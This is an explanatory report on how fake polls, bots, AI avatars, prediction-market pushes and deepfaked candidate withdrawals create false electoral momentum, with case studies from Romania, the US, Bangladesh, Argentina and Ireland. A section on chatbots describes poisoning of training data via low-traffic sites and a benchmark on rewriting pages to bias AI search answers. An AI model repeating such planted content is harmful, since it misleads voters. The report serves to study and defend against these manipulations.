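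They measure it by scoring each player's poll. If at least half of the people in the poll belong to the player's own party, the score is that fraction. Otherwise, the score is the other party's fraction with a minus sign. In the example, every yellow player scores 2/3, while half of the purple players score −2/3 and the other half score 1, so the purple average is 1/6. The difference between the two parties' averages, called the influence gap, is 1/2, the same as in the skewed network the researchers tested.

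They also tried placing six bots in the games, which always declared for their own party whatever the polls showed.

| What players saw | Average vote for the favoured party | Games in which either party won |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced polls | 48% (neither favoured) | 55% |
| Polls skewed towards one party | 57% | 45% |
| Six bots placed to help one party | 53% | 18% |
| Both parties' members seeing mostly their own side | 51% (neither favoured) | 15% |
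| Bots placed to help both parties | 50% (neither favoured) | 0% |

The skewed polls gave the favoured party significantly more votes and more wins. The one-sided bots raised its vote, but the increase in its wins was not statistically significant. Most games with one-sided bots ended in deadlock, as did every game in which both sides had bots.

The experiment shows that people respond to a distorted sample of other people's intentions. It is a poor guide to the size of the effect in an election, because bots filled a quarter of the places and the players lost money if they failed to agree. Most elections don't require a 60% majority, so voters have less reason to join the larger side. The closest real counterpart to the players' behavior is strategic voting.

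A false majority may also change what people are willing to say. In the 1970s, the German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed the spiral of silence, a theory that people who think they are in the minority keep quiet for fear of isolation. Their silence makes their view look rarer, so more of its supporters fall silent.

Among 1,000 hypothetical voters, 550 prefer candidate A and 450 prefer B. If 40% of each group post about their preference, 220 people speak up for A and 180 for B. If 41 bots join B's side, B appears to lead by 221 to 220. If a fifth of A's 220 speakers then go quiet, 176 remain, and B would still appear to lead by 180 to 176 after the platform deleted every bot.

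Ross and colleagues simulated this process in networks of artificial people. Without bots, the network settled on one publicly dominant view, and the best-connected member determined which one 60–70% of the time. In a highly polarised network, bots making up as little as 2–4% of participants could tip the climate of opinion in two out of three cases, depending on their positions in it and how densely it was connected.

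Other simulations support part of this result. *The Sound of Silence in Social Networks* (2024) modelled networks of up to two million members, and in one version a vocal minority came to dominate public discussion. But Wang (2014), in *Bringing Reference Groups Back*, found that the spiral does not always occur when simulated people also pay attention to their own reference groups, such as friends or colleagues. A voter whose whole family supports A is unlikely to be intimidated by strangers online. Since ballots are secret, someone who has stopped posting about A can still vote for A. The silence could affect the election only by making A's other supporters expect defeat.

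### Georgescu's TikTok campaign in Romania

Călin Georgescu, a relatively obscure far-right candidate, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with 23% of the vote, according to RFE/RL. On 6 December, two days before the runoff, the Constitutional Court annulled the election. The Wilson Center's *In Search of Russia's Digital Trace in Romania's Political Crisis* reports that the court cited the non-transparent use of digital technology and artificial intelligence, and violations attributed to "state actors".

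There is good evidence that fake accounts promoted Georgescu. VSquare quotes a TikTok report that the company removed a network of 27,217 accounts, operated through a seller of fake engagement, that had promoted him and the AUR party. *Why Romania's election was annulled and what happens next* describes intelligence files, declassified by the president, that listed 25,000 pro-Georgescu accounts that became highly active two weeks before the vote. Prosecutors also investigated a suspected troll farm that had used Russian email providers to create more than 20,000 accounts (Ernst, 2025, *Romanian prosecutors investigate suspected 'troll farm' promoting far-right candidate*). The three counts may include many of the same accounts.

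It is much less clear who was behind the campaign. Romanian authorities blamed Russia, but bne IntelliNews' *Romanian liberals orchestrated Georgescu campaign funding, investigation reveals* reports that nobody has produced concrete evidence and that an investigation traced some of the money to the Liberal party. In November 2026 President Nicușor Dan said that Russian influence had not been the legal reason for the annulment (Nitu, 2026, *Nicușor Dan, despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale*). The European Union's investigation of TikTok was still open in October 2026 (Hodea, 2026, *TikTok riscă o amendă de până la 6% din cifra de afaceri*). A month earlier, the head of a European Parliament committee had urged the Commission to publish what it had found about the platforms (Digi24, 2026, *Bruxelles-ul, îndemnat să publice ancheta privind anularea alegerilor*).

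The known methods hardly depended on generative AI, although the court referred to artificial intelligence. The operators registered accounts in bulk and bought engagement. Georgescu's videos also lacked the political labels that other candidates used, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Romania Exposes TikTok Propaganda Campaign Supporting Pro-Russian Candidate*. All of this was possible a decade ago. Nobody has shown that the campaign needed the better comments a language model could have written.

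No one has measured how many of Georgescu's 2.1 million votes the accounts produced. The network that TikTok removed had 70,800 followers in total, or about 2.6 per account. The follower count understates the network's possible reach, because bought engagement works by pushing a candidate's videos into other people's feeds. The network could also have won votes without creating any impression of momentum, by introducing an unknown candidate to people who then liked him.

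### AI-made Trump supporters

Accounts that depended on generative AI spread before the US midterm elections of November 2026. The New York Times found 304 TikTok accounts whose AI-generated presenters praised Donald Trump (reprinted in The Star as *Hundreds of fake pro-Trump avatars emerge on social media*, 2026). Researchers at Purdue University's Governance and Responsible AI Lab found another dozen on TikTok, Instagram and Facebook. Some posts had more than 500,000 views, and judging by the comments, many users seemed to take the presenters for real people. Neither the newspaper nor the researchers found a similar network on the left.

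The personas were attractive but carelessly made. A blonde at a racetrack, a brunette at a stadium and a redhead at a basketball court all told viewers, "If you support Trump, you just made a friend." One account changed its presenter's appearance six times in 37 videos. A persona whose video Trump reposted had a heavy foreign accent in her first two posts and an American one the next day.

Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit that teaches people about AI, thinks the makers wanted to give "an illusion of a consensus". TikTok reviewed the 304 accounts and concluded that they belonged to spammers seeking engagement, with no sign of a covert influence operation. Daniel Schiff of the Purdue lab also thinks many such personas have commercial goals, according to The Star's *Fervent and fake* (2026). The motive makes little difference to a viewer's impression of how many young women support Trump,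 but it does affect who sees the videos. Spammers gain most from people who already like the message, and those people are the least likely to change their vote.

Such accounts are fairly cheap to run. The co-founder of Doublespeed, a company that runs synthetic influencers for advertisers, estimates that each post costs $1 to $3. At that price, one post a day from each of the 304 accounts would cost about $9,000 to $27,000 a month. He says his company has declined requests for political work from Democrats, Republicans and foreign parties, but that other companies accept such contracts.

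### How many people the accounts reach

Posts, however cheap, are of little use if hardly any undecided voters see them. The best evidence for doubting their influence comes from the Russian Internet Research Agency's Twitter operation in 2016, which Schroeder and colleagues cite. One per cent of users accounted for 70% of exposure to its content, so the average user in that group saw about 230 times as much as the average user outside it. Researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout, which makes a large effect on either unlikely, although beliefs about who was ahead are a separate matter.

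*Puppets or partners?* (2026) notes that posts from bot farms often circulate within isolated clusters of fake accounts, where a hundred likes may come from a hundred programs. According to the paper, a more promising method for propagandists is to have real people post AI-written messages from their own accounts, as directed by a central organiser. These people's friends trust them, and each message can sound like its sender.

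*The strength of weak bots* (Keijzer and Mäs) found in a simulation that bots with little direct human contact could still spread falsehoods, because the few people they reached influenced others. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that generative AI can increase both the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but regards their effect on public opinion as an open question. No study has yet measured how many votes AI-run accounts changed by making a candidate look popular.

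### What chatbots and AI search report about candidates

A website with almost no human visitors can influence a chatbot's answers. Schroeder and colleagues describe the "Pravda" network, a pro-Kremlin operation that duplicates articles across hundreds of websites. The sites' poor design and low traffic suggest that they are meant mainly for the programs that collect text to train language models.

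AI search tools can be influenced more quickly because they look up web pages and summarise them, so no retraining is needed. In October 2026, a fake video accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its falsehoods, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. The video attacked his character, but a false report that a candidate was surging could spread in the same way.

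In *VoteGEO-Bench*, Zhang and Xiao (2026) studied how much a publisher could gain by rewriting pages for AI systems that use them to answer questions. They collected questions about the 2024 US presidential election and the 2026 Japanese general election, together with pages that search engines or chatbots had found for them. In each test, an AI system answered a question from a set of pages, then answered it again after the researchers had rewritten only one page. They compared how prominently a chosen candidate or party appeared in the two answers.

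Rewriting rarely helped unless the instructions named the candidate or party to promote, which makes sense because 92% of the American pages mentioned both major parties. Improving the organisation and arguments worked better than adding quotations and statistics or changing the wording. Telling the AI which party the user supported had a larger effect than rewriting, changing a party's exposure by up to 11.6 percentage points.

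The Japanese data suggest that campaigns have plenty of opportunity. The four chatbots took 25–44% of their cited sources from the websites of parties, candidates and other organisations, up to 22% from open platforms such as Reddit, and at most 3% from independent institutions such as government agencies.

The benchmark probably overstates how easily an outsider could exploit this, because it starts with pages a search has already found. It also counts mentions without checking whether they are favourable, so an answer describing a candidate's collapse could score as well as one describing a surge. Pages about the state of a race also do not last long in search results. Across seven days spread over the American campaign, only 3.1% of the pages Google returned for questions about public opinion appeared every time. Someone who wanted AI search to keep reporting a false surge would have to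 keep publishing new evidence of it.

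## How candidates, donors, news media and betting markets respond to false signals

A false sign of momentum can change an election even if most voters never see it, as long as it reaches the few people who decide whether a campaign continues. In the middle case of the earlier estimate, a fake poll shifted 0.2 points of the vote, but if a candidate with 15% support believes a fake poll and quits, most of those 15 points go to other candidates.

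### Why people repeat favourable numbers

Campaigns have the clearest motive to exploit unreliable polls. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why polling chaos could create big problems for American politics* (2026), several Democratic campaigns used such polls that year to suggest their candidates were surging, hoping to firm up support, attract donors and scare off rivals. Lis Smith, a senior aide on Pete Buttigieg's 2020 presidential campaign, predicts that every candidate in 2028 will have a "cooked poll factory".

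Betting odds serve the same purpose. Breen reports in *Prediction Market Odds Are Shaping Political Narratives, Raising Manipulation Questions* that Eric Swalwell, a congressman then running for governor of California, boasted of leading "every poll, every predictive market". There is no sign that anyone had manipulated his odds, but a candidate has as little reason to question flattering odds as Karen Bass's campaign had to question Median's poll.

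Donors want to back someone who can win, and for most of a primary campaign they have little to go on except polls. Those who have already given also have a reason to pass on good numbers, because their money is wasted if other donors hold back. Politicians also want to endorse the likely winner, since the winner may remember who backed the other side.

Polls give reporters an easy story. The University of Michigan's Center for Political Studies notes that campaign coverage tends to focus on who is ahead. The Democratic pollster John Anzalone complains in the Inquirer article that the media will "report on every poll that has a university or college on it", whatever its methods.

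Together, these reactions can make a false signal come true. If a fake poll shows a candidate losing support, some donors might hold back. She would then buy fewer advertisements and lose actual support, so the next genuine poll would seem to confirm the fake one. Lost donations could make the snowball effect that Mehrabian feared last longer than changes in votes alone would, and a candidate who has already cancelled her advertising cannot easily undo the damage.

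### Three Democratic primaries in 2026

Primaries in Wisconsin, Michigan and Maine show how strongly polls can affect the people around a campaign. Most of these polls were real, not AI fakes. They were badly wrong in Wisconsin and Michigan, but nothing suggests they were wrong in Maine.

In Wisconsin, the former lieutenant governor Mandela Barnes left the race for governor on 30 July, twelve days before the primary. He said it had "become very clear who our nominee is going to be" but did not name anyone (Spears, 2026, *Mandela Barnes drops out of primary for Wisconsin governor*). He evidently meant Francesca Hong, whom a Marquette poll had put far ahead the day before, although about a third of primary voters were undecided. Hong lost to David Crowley by half a point. The poll may not have been Barnes's only reason for leaving, since the Associated Press (2026) reported that he quit amid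 news that the state party had reviewed past allegations of inappropriate behaviour.

Crowley, the eventual winner, had dropped out earlier and then come back, as a PBS Wisconsin discussion recounts. Barnes's exit may also have helped him. If most of Barnes's remaining supporters preferred Crowley to Hong, a few thousand of them could have supplied Crowley's whole margin of victory. In that case, the polls, which did not predict his win, would have contributed to it.

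In Michigan's Senate primary, Haley Stevens, a moderate congresswoman, trailed Abdul El-Sayed, a progressive, by double digits in each of the last eight public polls but lost by only about one point. The Inquirer article reports that after she voted, journalists first asked her how El-Sayed had built such a large lead. Stevens wrote that the polls had at first "spooked" her and could have paralysed her campaign. El-Sayed's advisers privately expected a big win, and on the weekend before the vote he was at a poolside party with social media influencers. Despite the polls, Governor Gretchen Whitmer endorsed Stevens late in the race.

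Stevens blames the error on pollsters' move from telephone interviews to online and text-message surveys, which she thinks reach too many young people. Her explanation is plausible, but telephone polls can also be badly wrong. Whatever the cause, if eight polls share the same fault, their agreement makes them look more reliable than they are.

Maine's governor, Janet Mills, ended her Senate campaign on 30 April, five weeks before the primary, saying she lacked the financial resources to continue, according to Axios' *Janet Mills drops out of Maine Senate race, clearing way for Platner* (2026). The Inquirer article says that low poll numbers had "starved her of money". Her rival, the political newcomer Graham Platner, won nearly 72% of the vote, as Axios' *Graham Platner says he's "suspending" Maine Senate bid* (2026) reports. He withdrew in July, ten weeks after Mills left the race, following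 a rape allegation, which he denied. Her exit shows that an early loss of confidence can have lasting effects, even though the polls that contributed to it may have been accurate.

These cases probably show the largest effect a forger could hope for. Many polls favoured Hong and El-Sayed, some from established pollsters, and a single fake would have been one figure among them. The closest case with an actual fake is Mallory McMorrow's. She was running against Stevens in Michigan and left the race after Wedgewood's false poll, but genuine polls also showed her well behind. A fake poll may work better in private. A campaign can show a donor a poll that it never publishes, so no aggregator or rival pollster can check it, and AI makes it easy to write a convincing report for such a poll.

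### How much money polls move

Yeargain (2020) argues in the law review article *Fake Polls, Real Consequences* that polls can help or hurt a campaign's fundraising and determine who takes part in debates. This is very likely true, but there is no good estimate of how much money a false poll would gain or cost a candidate.

In Maine, Mills raised $2.6 million and Platner raised $4 million in the last quarter before she quit, according to WBUR (2026). The polls cannot explain the whole $1.4 million gap, because Platner had outraised her throughout, his events had drawn thousands of people, and some Democrats wanted a candidate younger than Mills, who was 78. Popularity raises both poll numbers and donations, so it is hard to tell whether polls affect donations, just as it is hard to tell whether they change votes. A party could measure the effect on donations by sending different genuine polls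 to randomly chosen groups of donors and comparing how much they gave.

Shannon Hunt-Scott, a large Democratic donor in California, told the Inquirer that the polling misses called into question whether polls had "any empirical value" as a guide to giving. If other donors agree, both fake and accurate polls will have less influence on donations, and a little-known candidate who has real support will find it harder to prove it.

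### From polls to odds to television

Traders on prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket buy and sell contracts in response to the same polls, and news outlets report the resulting prices as probabilities. CNN has a partnership with Kalshi and regularly shows its odds on air, and the parent company of The Wall Street Journal has a partnership with Polymarket. Columbia Journalism Review describes such partnerships as a claim to offer certainty after the polling and forecasting failures of 2016.

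Betting odds implied a nearly certain result before each of the two inaccurately polled primaries. The day before Michigan voted, Kalshi gave El-Sayed a 97% chance of winning. He won by one point, a margin that is hard to reconcile with such high odds. Polymarket gave Crowley a 3.6% chance on the morning of the Wisconsin primary, which he won.

The odds, like published forecasts, depend on how large an error people expect in the polls. With a 15-point lead, El-Sayed would have about a 97% chance of winning if such leads are typically off by 8 points, but about an 84% chance if they are typically off by 15. Each of the last eight public polls in Michigan missed the final margin by at least 9 points. Traders who assume that primary polls are as accurate as general election polls will therefore produce overconfident odds even from genuine polls, and a viewer who sees only the odds cannot tell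 what the traders assumed.

The odds can also look like independent confirmation of the poll. Eddie Vale, a strategist who worked for Crowley, told Michigan Public that traders were "just reacting belatedly to public information". That fits Wisconsin, where Kalshi and the polls both had Crowley as a long shot. But traders do compare polls. When two Michigan polls in July put different candidates safely ahead, El-Sayed's price stood in the 60s, down from a peak of 87%, according to Evans's *Prediction Markets Tighten On Michigan Democratic Senate Primary*.

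People remember the races that betting markets got wrong, so a few misses do not prove that the odds are generally poor. Axios' *Hot off accurate Mamdani, Trump calls, prediction markets show surprising muscle* (2025) credits the markets with correctly predicting New York's 2025 mayoral primary. The investor Brad Tusk says in the article that many people betting on that race were probably far from New York and relying on thirdhand information. Such traders would have trouble spotting a false poll.

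### Making money from a false poll

A trader can profit from a false poll by buying contracts, publishing the poll and selling when the price rises. Other traders need to believe the poll for only a few minutes. The trader who published it also knows the price will probably fall back, and can bet on that too.

The best-known suspected case dates from July 2017, when an unknown outfit called Delphi Analytica published a poll of Michigan's Senate race. It showed the musician Kid Rock, who had not declared his candidacy, leading Senator Debbie Stabenow by 30% to 26%. Yeargain recounts that her price on PredictIt, a small prediction market, fell from 78 cents to 63 and ended the day at 70. By Bayes' rule, the fall to 63 means that traders at first treated the poll as about twice as likely to appear if Stabenow was going to lose as if she was going to win. The fake Bass poll in Los Angeles in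 2026 moved prices much less, which suggests that traders have become warier or that they found that poll less believable.

In theory, a trader could have bought contracts against Stabenow at 22 cents and sold them at 37. PredictIt capped individual investments at $850, enough for about 3,860 contracts, so the profit would have been at most about $580 before fees. The actual profit would have been lower, because buying that many contracts in a small market raises their price. Larger markets allow larger stakes. In *KalshiEX LLC v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2024), federal appeals court judges noted that Kalshi planned to let some traders invest up to $100 million in a contract.

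The journalist Harry Enten investigated Delphi and could not find a real person in charge. He told Michigan Public (2017) that the people behind it seemed to have published the poll because they were active in the betting markets. A Delphi representative denied this, according to the Detroit Metro Times (2017). The appeals judges were also not convinced that the example showed lasting harm, since Kid Rock never ran and Stabenow won easily. But the election result would not have mattered to a forger who wanted a quick profit.

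### Pushing the price to make news

Someone can also buy a candidate's contracts so that the rising price looks like momentum. Partisans did this long before the internet. Rhode and Strumpf (2006), in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, studied the election betting that flourished in New York between 1880 and 1944, when newspapers printed the odds almost daily in the weeks before an election. In 1916, people bet the equivalent of $158 million in 2000 prices, more than twice what the campaigns spent. Supporters of the Democratic machine, Tammany Hall, were notorious for offering bets at misleading odds and withdrawing the offer when someone accepted. One Democrat claimed in 1916 that farmers who favoured Woodrow Wilson were wavering because the odds made them fear that Wilson would lose and their neighbours would learn they had voted for him.

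An anonymous trader's motive is harder to establish. In *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Rothschild and Sethi (2015) analysed every transaction over two years in the 2012 presidential market on the exchange Intrade, and warned that wealthy partisans could manipulate such markets. One trader placed large bids on Mitt Romney, possibly to lift donations and morale, but possibly because they believed he would win.

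Eric Zitzewitz, an economist who studies these markets, told Breen that the risk of false momentum is probably greatest early in a primary, when candidates compete to become the main choice of one wing of the party. He thinks swing voters in a two-candidate race are less likely to follow the odds. His view fits the research on strategic voting. Donors also have the least other information early in a primary.

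### Whether traders correct a false price

The usual defence of prediction markets is that traders can profit by correcting manipulation. Suppose well-informed traders put a candidate's chance at 40%, and a partisan buys contracts until the price reaches 60 cents. Anyone who sells at that price can expect to gain 20 cents per contract on average, so traders should keep selling until the price comes back down. This works only if enough traders notice, have money to spare and have a reason other than the price to believe the 40% estimate.

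Kalshi says its traders correct distorted prices extremely fast. It studied a trader who bet more than a million dollars on Spencer Pratt, the Republican candidate in the Los Angeles mayoral primary, and reported that the money moved the odds for only nine seconds. Kalshi has an interest in this conclusion because its business depends on people trusting its prices. Its head of enforcement has said that candidates "probably should" follow its forecasts, according to Front Office Sports.

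The older independent research broadly supports Kalshi. Rhode and Strumpf examined two sudden falls in George W. Bush's price on the exchange TradeSports in 2004, and 19 newspaper allegations of manipulation from the New York betting era. They also ran an experiment during the 2000 election on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange. They placed 11 sets of bets late in the evening, when few traders were watching, and used a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index to choose which party to back. Iowa offered two linked contracts, one on who would win the popular vote and one on each candidate's share of it. When the researchers bet on only one, the other's price hardly moved, which suggests that traders did not mistake the bets for news.

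Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, reached a less comforting result with a much larger experiment. In 817 markets on Manifold, where people bet with a currency that they could convert into charitable donations, they randomly raised the price by five percentage points, lowered it by five or left it alone. The gap between the raised and lowered markets was about 10 points at first and still about 5.6 points after 60 days. They then repeated the test with four-point changes in 110 markets whose currency people could exchange for dollars. Moving each price cost them an average of $15.72.

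| Market | Attempt to move the price | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| TradeSports, September 2004 | Bush's price fell 13 points in 14 minutes | Effect lasted about 45 minutes more |
| TradeSports, October 2004 | Bush's price fell 44 points in three minutes | Mostly recovered within minutes |
| Iowa, 2000 | 11 planned sets of bets, $3,116 in all | Half undone in two hours, the rest within 12 |
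| New York, 1880–1944 | 19 alleged manipulations | Presidential odds back to normal in about two days; some local effects lasted longer |
| Manifold, 2023–24 | Random pushes of five points | 75% of the gap left after a week, 56% after 60 days |
| Manifold, real money, 2024–25 | Random pushes of four points | Gap shrank but was still visible after six days |
| Kalshi, 2026 (its own account) | More than $1 million on Pratt | Odds moved for nine seconds |

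The size of the push probably explains part of the disagreement. A collapse from 54 to 10 in three minutes is so implausible that traders rush to buy, while a rise from 40 to 45 could be a reasonable reaction to news. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that the effects of their pushes lasted because the pushes were small enough to be believable. Their experiment was also large enough to detect small effects that a study with only 11 sets of bets could miss.

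The number of traders also matters. The average Manifold market had only 27 traders before the push. After a week, traders had undone 33% of the push in markets with an above-average number of participants and 17% in the others. They had undone 47% where a separate forecasting site covered the same question and 23% where it did not, though that difference could be due to chance. A presidential contract on Kalshi has far more traders than these markets and many polls to compare it with, while a contract on a state legislative primary may have few of either. But Rasooly and Rozzi caution that a push might last longer in a market with a lot of money in it, because undoing it takes more money and other traders may think a huge bet reflects inside knowledge.

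Even a quick correction only returns the price to its earlier level, which may be wrong. In the days before the Los Angeles primary, both Kalshi and Polymarket favoured Pratt for second place, although the largest polls of likely voters had him third, according to Michigan Public's *Kalshi and Polymarket crack down on paid influencers claiming election fraud* (2026). On 1 June, just before the vote, Kalshi traders gave him an 82% chance of reaching the runoff, but he came third. The million-dollar bet may have had nothing to do with the overestimate, since DeFi Rate's *Pratt Falls to Third in LA Mayor Race* attributes it to his celebrity, Donald Trump's backing and his appeal as an outsider.

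Traders did better once there were votes to count. On the Friday after the primary, Pratt still led Nithya Raman by about 33,000 votes, but his chance of advancing had fallen to 23% on Kalshi because traders had worked out that the remaining ballots would favour her. By then, an influencer with 1.7 million followers, whom Kalshi was paying, had already shared its high odds for Pratt along with claims that someone was stealing the election from him. Semafor reports that Kalshi asked some of its influencers to delete such posts.

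The nine seconds are therefore weak evidence about the effect of false polls. Traders can profit by betting against a large bet because it gives them no new reason to think that a candidate will win, whereas a believable poll gives all of them the same reason at once. In Wisconsin, most of the people who might have corrected Crowley's price were looking at the same misleading figures.

A false price can also get press coverage after traders have corrected it. Rhode and Strumpf estimate that the October 2004 attack on Bush's price involved about $20,000. If the trader had immediately bought back the contracts, he or she would have lost a little over a tenth of that. The price soon recovered, but the press covered the episode widely, including in The Wall Street Journal, where a full-page advertisement would have cost $200,000.

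## False withdrawals and false results around polling day

A false report that a candidate has quit is the most extreme false signal. A false poll can at most suggest that the candidate will lose, but voters who believe a report of withdrawal have little reason to vote for the candidate, however much they like them.

A false withdrawal should therefore change the behavior of far more of the people who believe it than a false poll would. In the middle case of the earlier estimate, a false poll moved the candidate's share by 0.2 points. Suppose that a false withdrawal also reaches 20% of voters and convinces half of them. If the candidate has 30% support, and nine in ten supporters who believe the report switch or stay at home, the candidate would lose 30 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 2.7 points of support, more than thirteen times as much.

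The nine-in-ten figure is a guess, and even a genuine withdrawal does not remove all of a candidate's support. Jim Gavin stopped campaigning for the Irish presidency on 5 October 2025, too late to take his name off the ballot. The Irish Times' *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025) reports that he still had 5% in a poll published eleven days later.

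A false withdrawal is also easier to refute than a false poll, because the candidate can disprove it with one post. The forger therefore has to reach voters just before they vote, as happened in most of the known cases.

### Bangladesh, 2024 and 2026

Two deepfakes, AI-made imitations of real people, appeared around Bangladesh's parliamentary election of 7 January 2024. They showed Abdullah Nahid Nigar and Beauty Begum, independent candidates in different constituencies, each announcing that they had quit and endorsing a rival. According to Aman, in *How disinformation played during the Bangladesh national election*, the forgers had animated still photographs and added computer-generated voices. The two videos had very similar wording, and the Facebook pages that spread them had opened on the same day, so one operator may have made both.

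In *Fake News of Candidate withdrawing from election circulated on Facebook*, Raso reports that the Nigar video's caption said she was withdrawing out of respect for the prime minister's decision and asked people to vote for Shamim Haider Patwari of the Jatiya Party. The story was believable because the prime minister's party had withdrawn its own candidate from the seat under an agreement with the Jatiya Party. The endorsement made the fake more useful by encouraging her supporters to switch to her main rival instead of staying at home.

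The lips did not match the words, but comments under the video included "Good news" and "Good initiative taken". Aman and Raso both take these comments as signs that many viewers believed the video. Some of the comments may have come from Patwari's supporters or from accounts the forger controlled. Nigar's two Facebook pages, with about 4,000 and 6,500 likes, posted denials and pictures of her visiting polling stations.

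Nigar won and Begum lost, by less than 3,000 votes according to the Indian fact-checking site BOOM. The fake could therefore have decided Begum's seat if about 1,500 of her supporters thought she had quit and voted for the winner instead. That is a small number compared with the roughly 720,000 voters in the two constituencies, but nobody measured how many people switched, and BOOM doubts that anyone could. Nigar's victory doesn't show that the method failed either, since her margin might have been larger without it.

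Forgers in the same election also faked withdrawals without AI. One candidate said someone had hacked his Facebook account to announce that he was quitting. In other cases, forgers opened an account in a candidate's name or altered a photocard, an image of a headline with a news outlet's logo.

Photocards were still in use two years later, although AI video was by then cheap and common. On election day, 12 February 2026, a Facebook profile posted a card with the logo of CHTNews, a regional news site, claiming that Dharmajyoti Chakma, an independent candidate in Khagrachhari, had withdrawn in favour of another independent, Samiran Dewan. A separate false report said that Dewan had withdrawn too. Neeti Chakma of Dismislab found that CHTNews had labelled the card a fake and that both candidates had denied withdrawing. Dismislab's Rahman describes other false reports that year naming candidates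 from Jamaat, the BNP and Islami Andolan.

A photocard may work better than a deepfake for faking a withdrawal. It doesn't require a convincing imitation of the candidate's voice or lip movements, and the news is short enough to fit in a headline. The outlet's logo makes it credible, much as the Globo newsreader did in Brazil. AI helps most when people want to hear the news from the candidate.

### The fake Macri video in Buenos Aires

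On the night before Buenos Aires elected city legislators on 18 May 2025, a deepfake of Mauricio Macri, the former president of Argentina, spread on X. The fake Macri announced that he was withdrawing Silvia Lospennato, the leading candidate of his party, PRO, and endorsed Manuel Adorni, the candidate of President Javier Milei's party. According to *Milei, Macri exchange insults as fake AI video angers PRO* (Buenos Aires Times, 2025), pro-Milei accounts shared the clip. By faking the party leader instead of the candidate, the forger used a voice that PRO voters knew well and that had the authority to redirect them.

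According to the order in Tribunal Electoral de la Ciudad de Buenos Aires' *Jarvis, Ezequiel Edgardo sobre causas electorales* (2025), PRO's alliance complained at 22:57 on Saturday. A court official confirmed that nine accounts had posted the video, and Macri denied it on his verified account. The three judges signed their order between 02:43 and 02:49 on Sunday. They found that the video was false, confirmed that Lospennato was still standing, and gave X two hours to delete the posts. The two hours would begin only when X received the order, and the judges left PRO's lawyers to write and deliver the notice.

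The court sat through the night and took less than four hours, and the earliest deadline it could set was shortly before five in the morning, a few hours before polls opened. Anyone who had seen the clip on Saturday evening and gone to bed might have voted without seeing the denial or ruling.

Adorni's list came first and Lospennato's third. Buenos Aires Herald's *Mauricio Macri denounces deepfake AI videos spread by pro-Milei trolls* reports that Macri called the video "an attempt at electoral fraud". But he also said that its makers had failed to influence voters, according to La Nación's *Patricia Bullrich respaldó a LLA tras el video falso*, though he had no measurement to support this. The accusation of fraud served his party whether or not the video had changed any votes, and so did the claim that its voters were too sensible to be fooled.

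The same method appeared again before Argentina's national legislative election five months later. Particle News' *Argentina opens two probes into AI deepfakes targeting Taiana and Macri* describes a clip in which Jorge Taiana, an opposition candidate, appeared to quit the race and ask people to vote for the Left Front. OECD's *Argentine Justice Investigates AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Targeting Political Candidates During 2025 Elections* (2025) reports that the videos led to judicial investigations.

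False endorsements without a claimed withdrawal were more common in Brazil. Verificado's *Cómo la inteligencia artificial está influyendo en la desinformación electoral en Brasil* (2026) found that the most frequent use of AI in the campaign for the October 2026 election was deepfakes of people appearing to back a candidate, which drew millions of views. A false endorsement can circulate for weeks because the person shown may not notice it or may not think it worth denying.

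### The fake news bulletin in Ireland

Three days before Ireland's presidential election of 24 October 2025, a Facebook account called "RTÉ News AI" posted a video that imitated a bulletin from the national broadcaster, RTÉ. A fake newsreader announced that Catherine Connolly, the independent candidate who was leading the polls by 38% to 20%, had withdrawn. A fake Connolly confirmed it "with great regret", and a supporter in the crowd cried "No, Catherine." A fake political correspondent said that the election had been cancelled and that Connolly's rival, Heather Humphreys, would become president automatically.

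The false cancellation matters because Irish voters rank the presidential candidates. Someone who had heard an uncertain rumour that Connolly had withdrawn could still put her first and name a second choice without wasting their vote, but a voter who thought there was no election would not go to the polling station. The fake therefore targeted turnout more than strategic voting. Gavin's real withdrawal sixteen days earlier had probably made another one easier to believe.

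ISD's *Irish Presidential Election 2025* (2025), by researchers who monitor online extremism and disinformation, describes the video as highly convincing and most of the other AI content they found as low quality. Barry Scannell, a lawyer who advises the Irish government on AI, wrote that he had checked other news sites before he thought to look at which page had posted it, according to RTÉ's *AI-generated deepfake videos target presidential election*. The account's name contained the letters "AI", and YouTube had labelled its copy as synthetic, but Facebook had not.

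Art O'Leary, the head of Ireland's Electoral Commission, later told a parliamentary committee that his office "caught it within minutes", according to RTÉ's *Tackling AI deepfakes like 'whack-a-mole'*. But The Irish Times found that the video was live on Facebook for almost 12 hours and that Meta, which owns Facebook, removed the account after the Irish Independent newspaper contacted the company. If both accounts are right, most of the delay came after officials spotted the fake. At the time, the commission's legal powers over disinformation were not in force and it depended on voluntary cooperation from the platforms, according to ODIHR's *Ireland, Presidential Election, 24 October 2025* (2026), a report by international election observers.

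The video had almost 30,000 views and nearly 200 shares. The Irish Post puts the total for all the fake videos at nearly 200,000 views. If each of the 30,000 views had come from a different Irish voter, those viewers would have made up 0.8% of the 3.6 million people on the register. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that tracks elections, puts turnout at 45.8%, or about 1.65 million people, so losing all 30,000 would have reduced Connolly's share of the vote by less than two points. She won with a majority of first preferences.

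*Presidential Election Study Gives Insights on Voter and Non-Voter Motivations and Experiences* (2026), from Ireland's Electoral Commission, Coimisiún Toghcháin, describes three surveys of the same 1,312 people: one early in the campaign, one from 17 to 23 October and one after the vote. The fake appeared midway through the second, so researchers could in principle measure its effect by comparing people who answered before 21 October with those who answered later. But at a reach of 0.8%, only about eleven of the 1,312 would have seen the video, too few to detect an effect. The commission's announced findings do not cover the deepfake.

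### False results and claims of victory

Results can be faked as well as withdrawals. Before the count, the most convincing thing to fake is an exit poll, because it is based on votes already cast, which interviewers ask people about as they leave the polling station. A fake exit poll published while voting continues could keep people at home, as genuine results did in France's overseas territories. After the polls close it can no longer change votes, but it can still affect which official result people find surprising.

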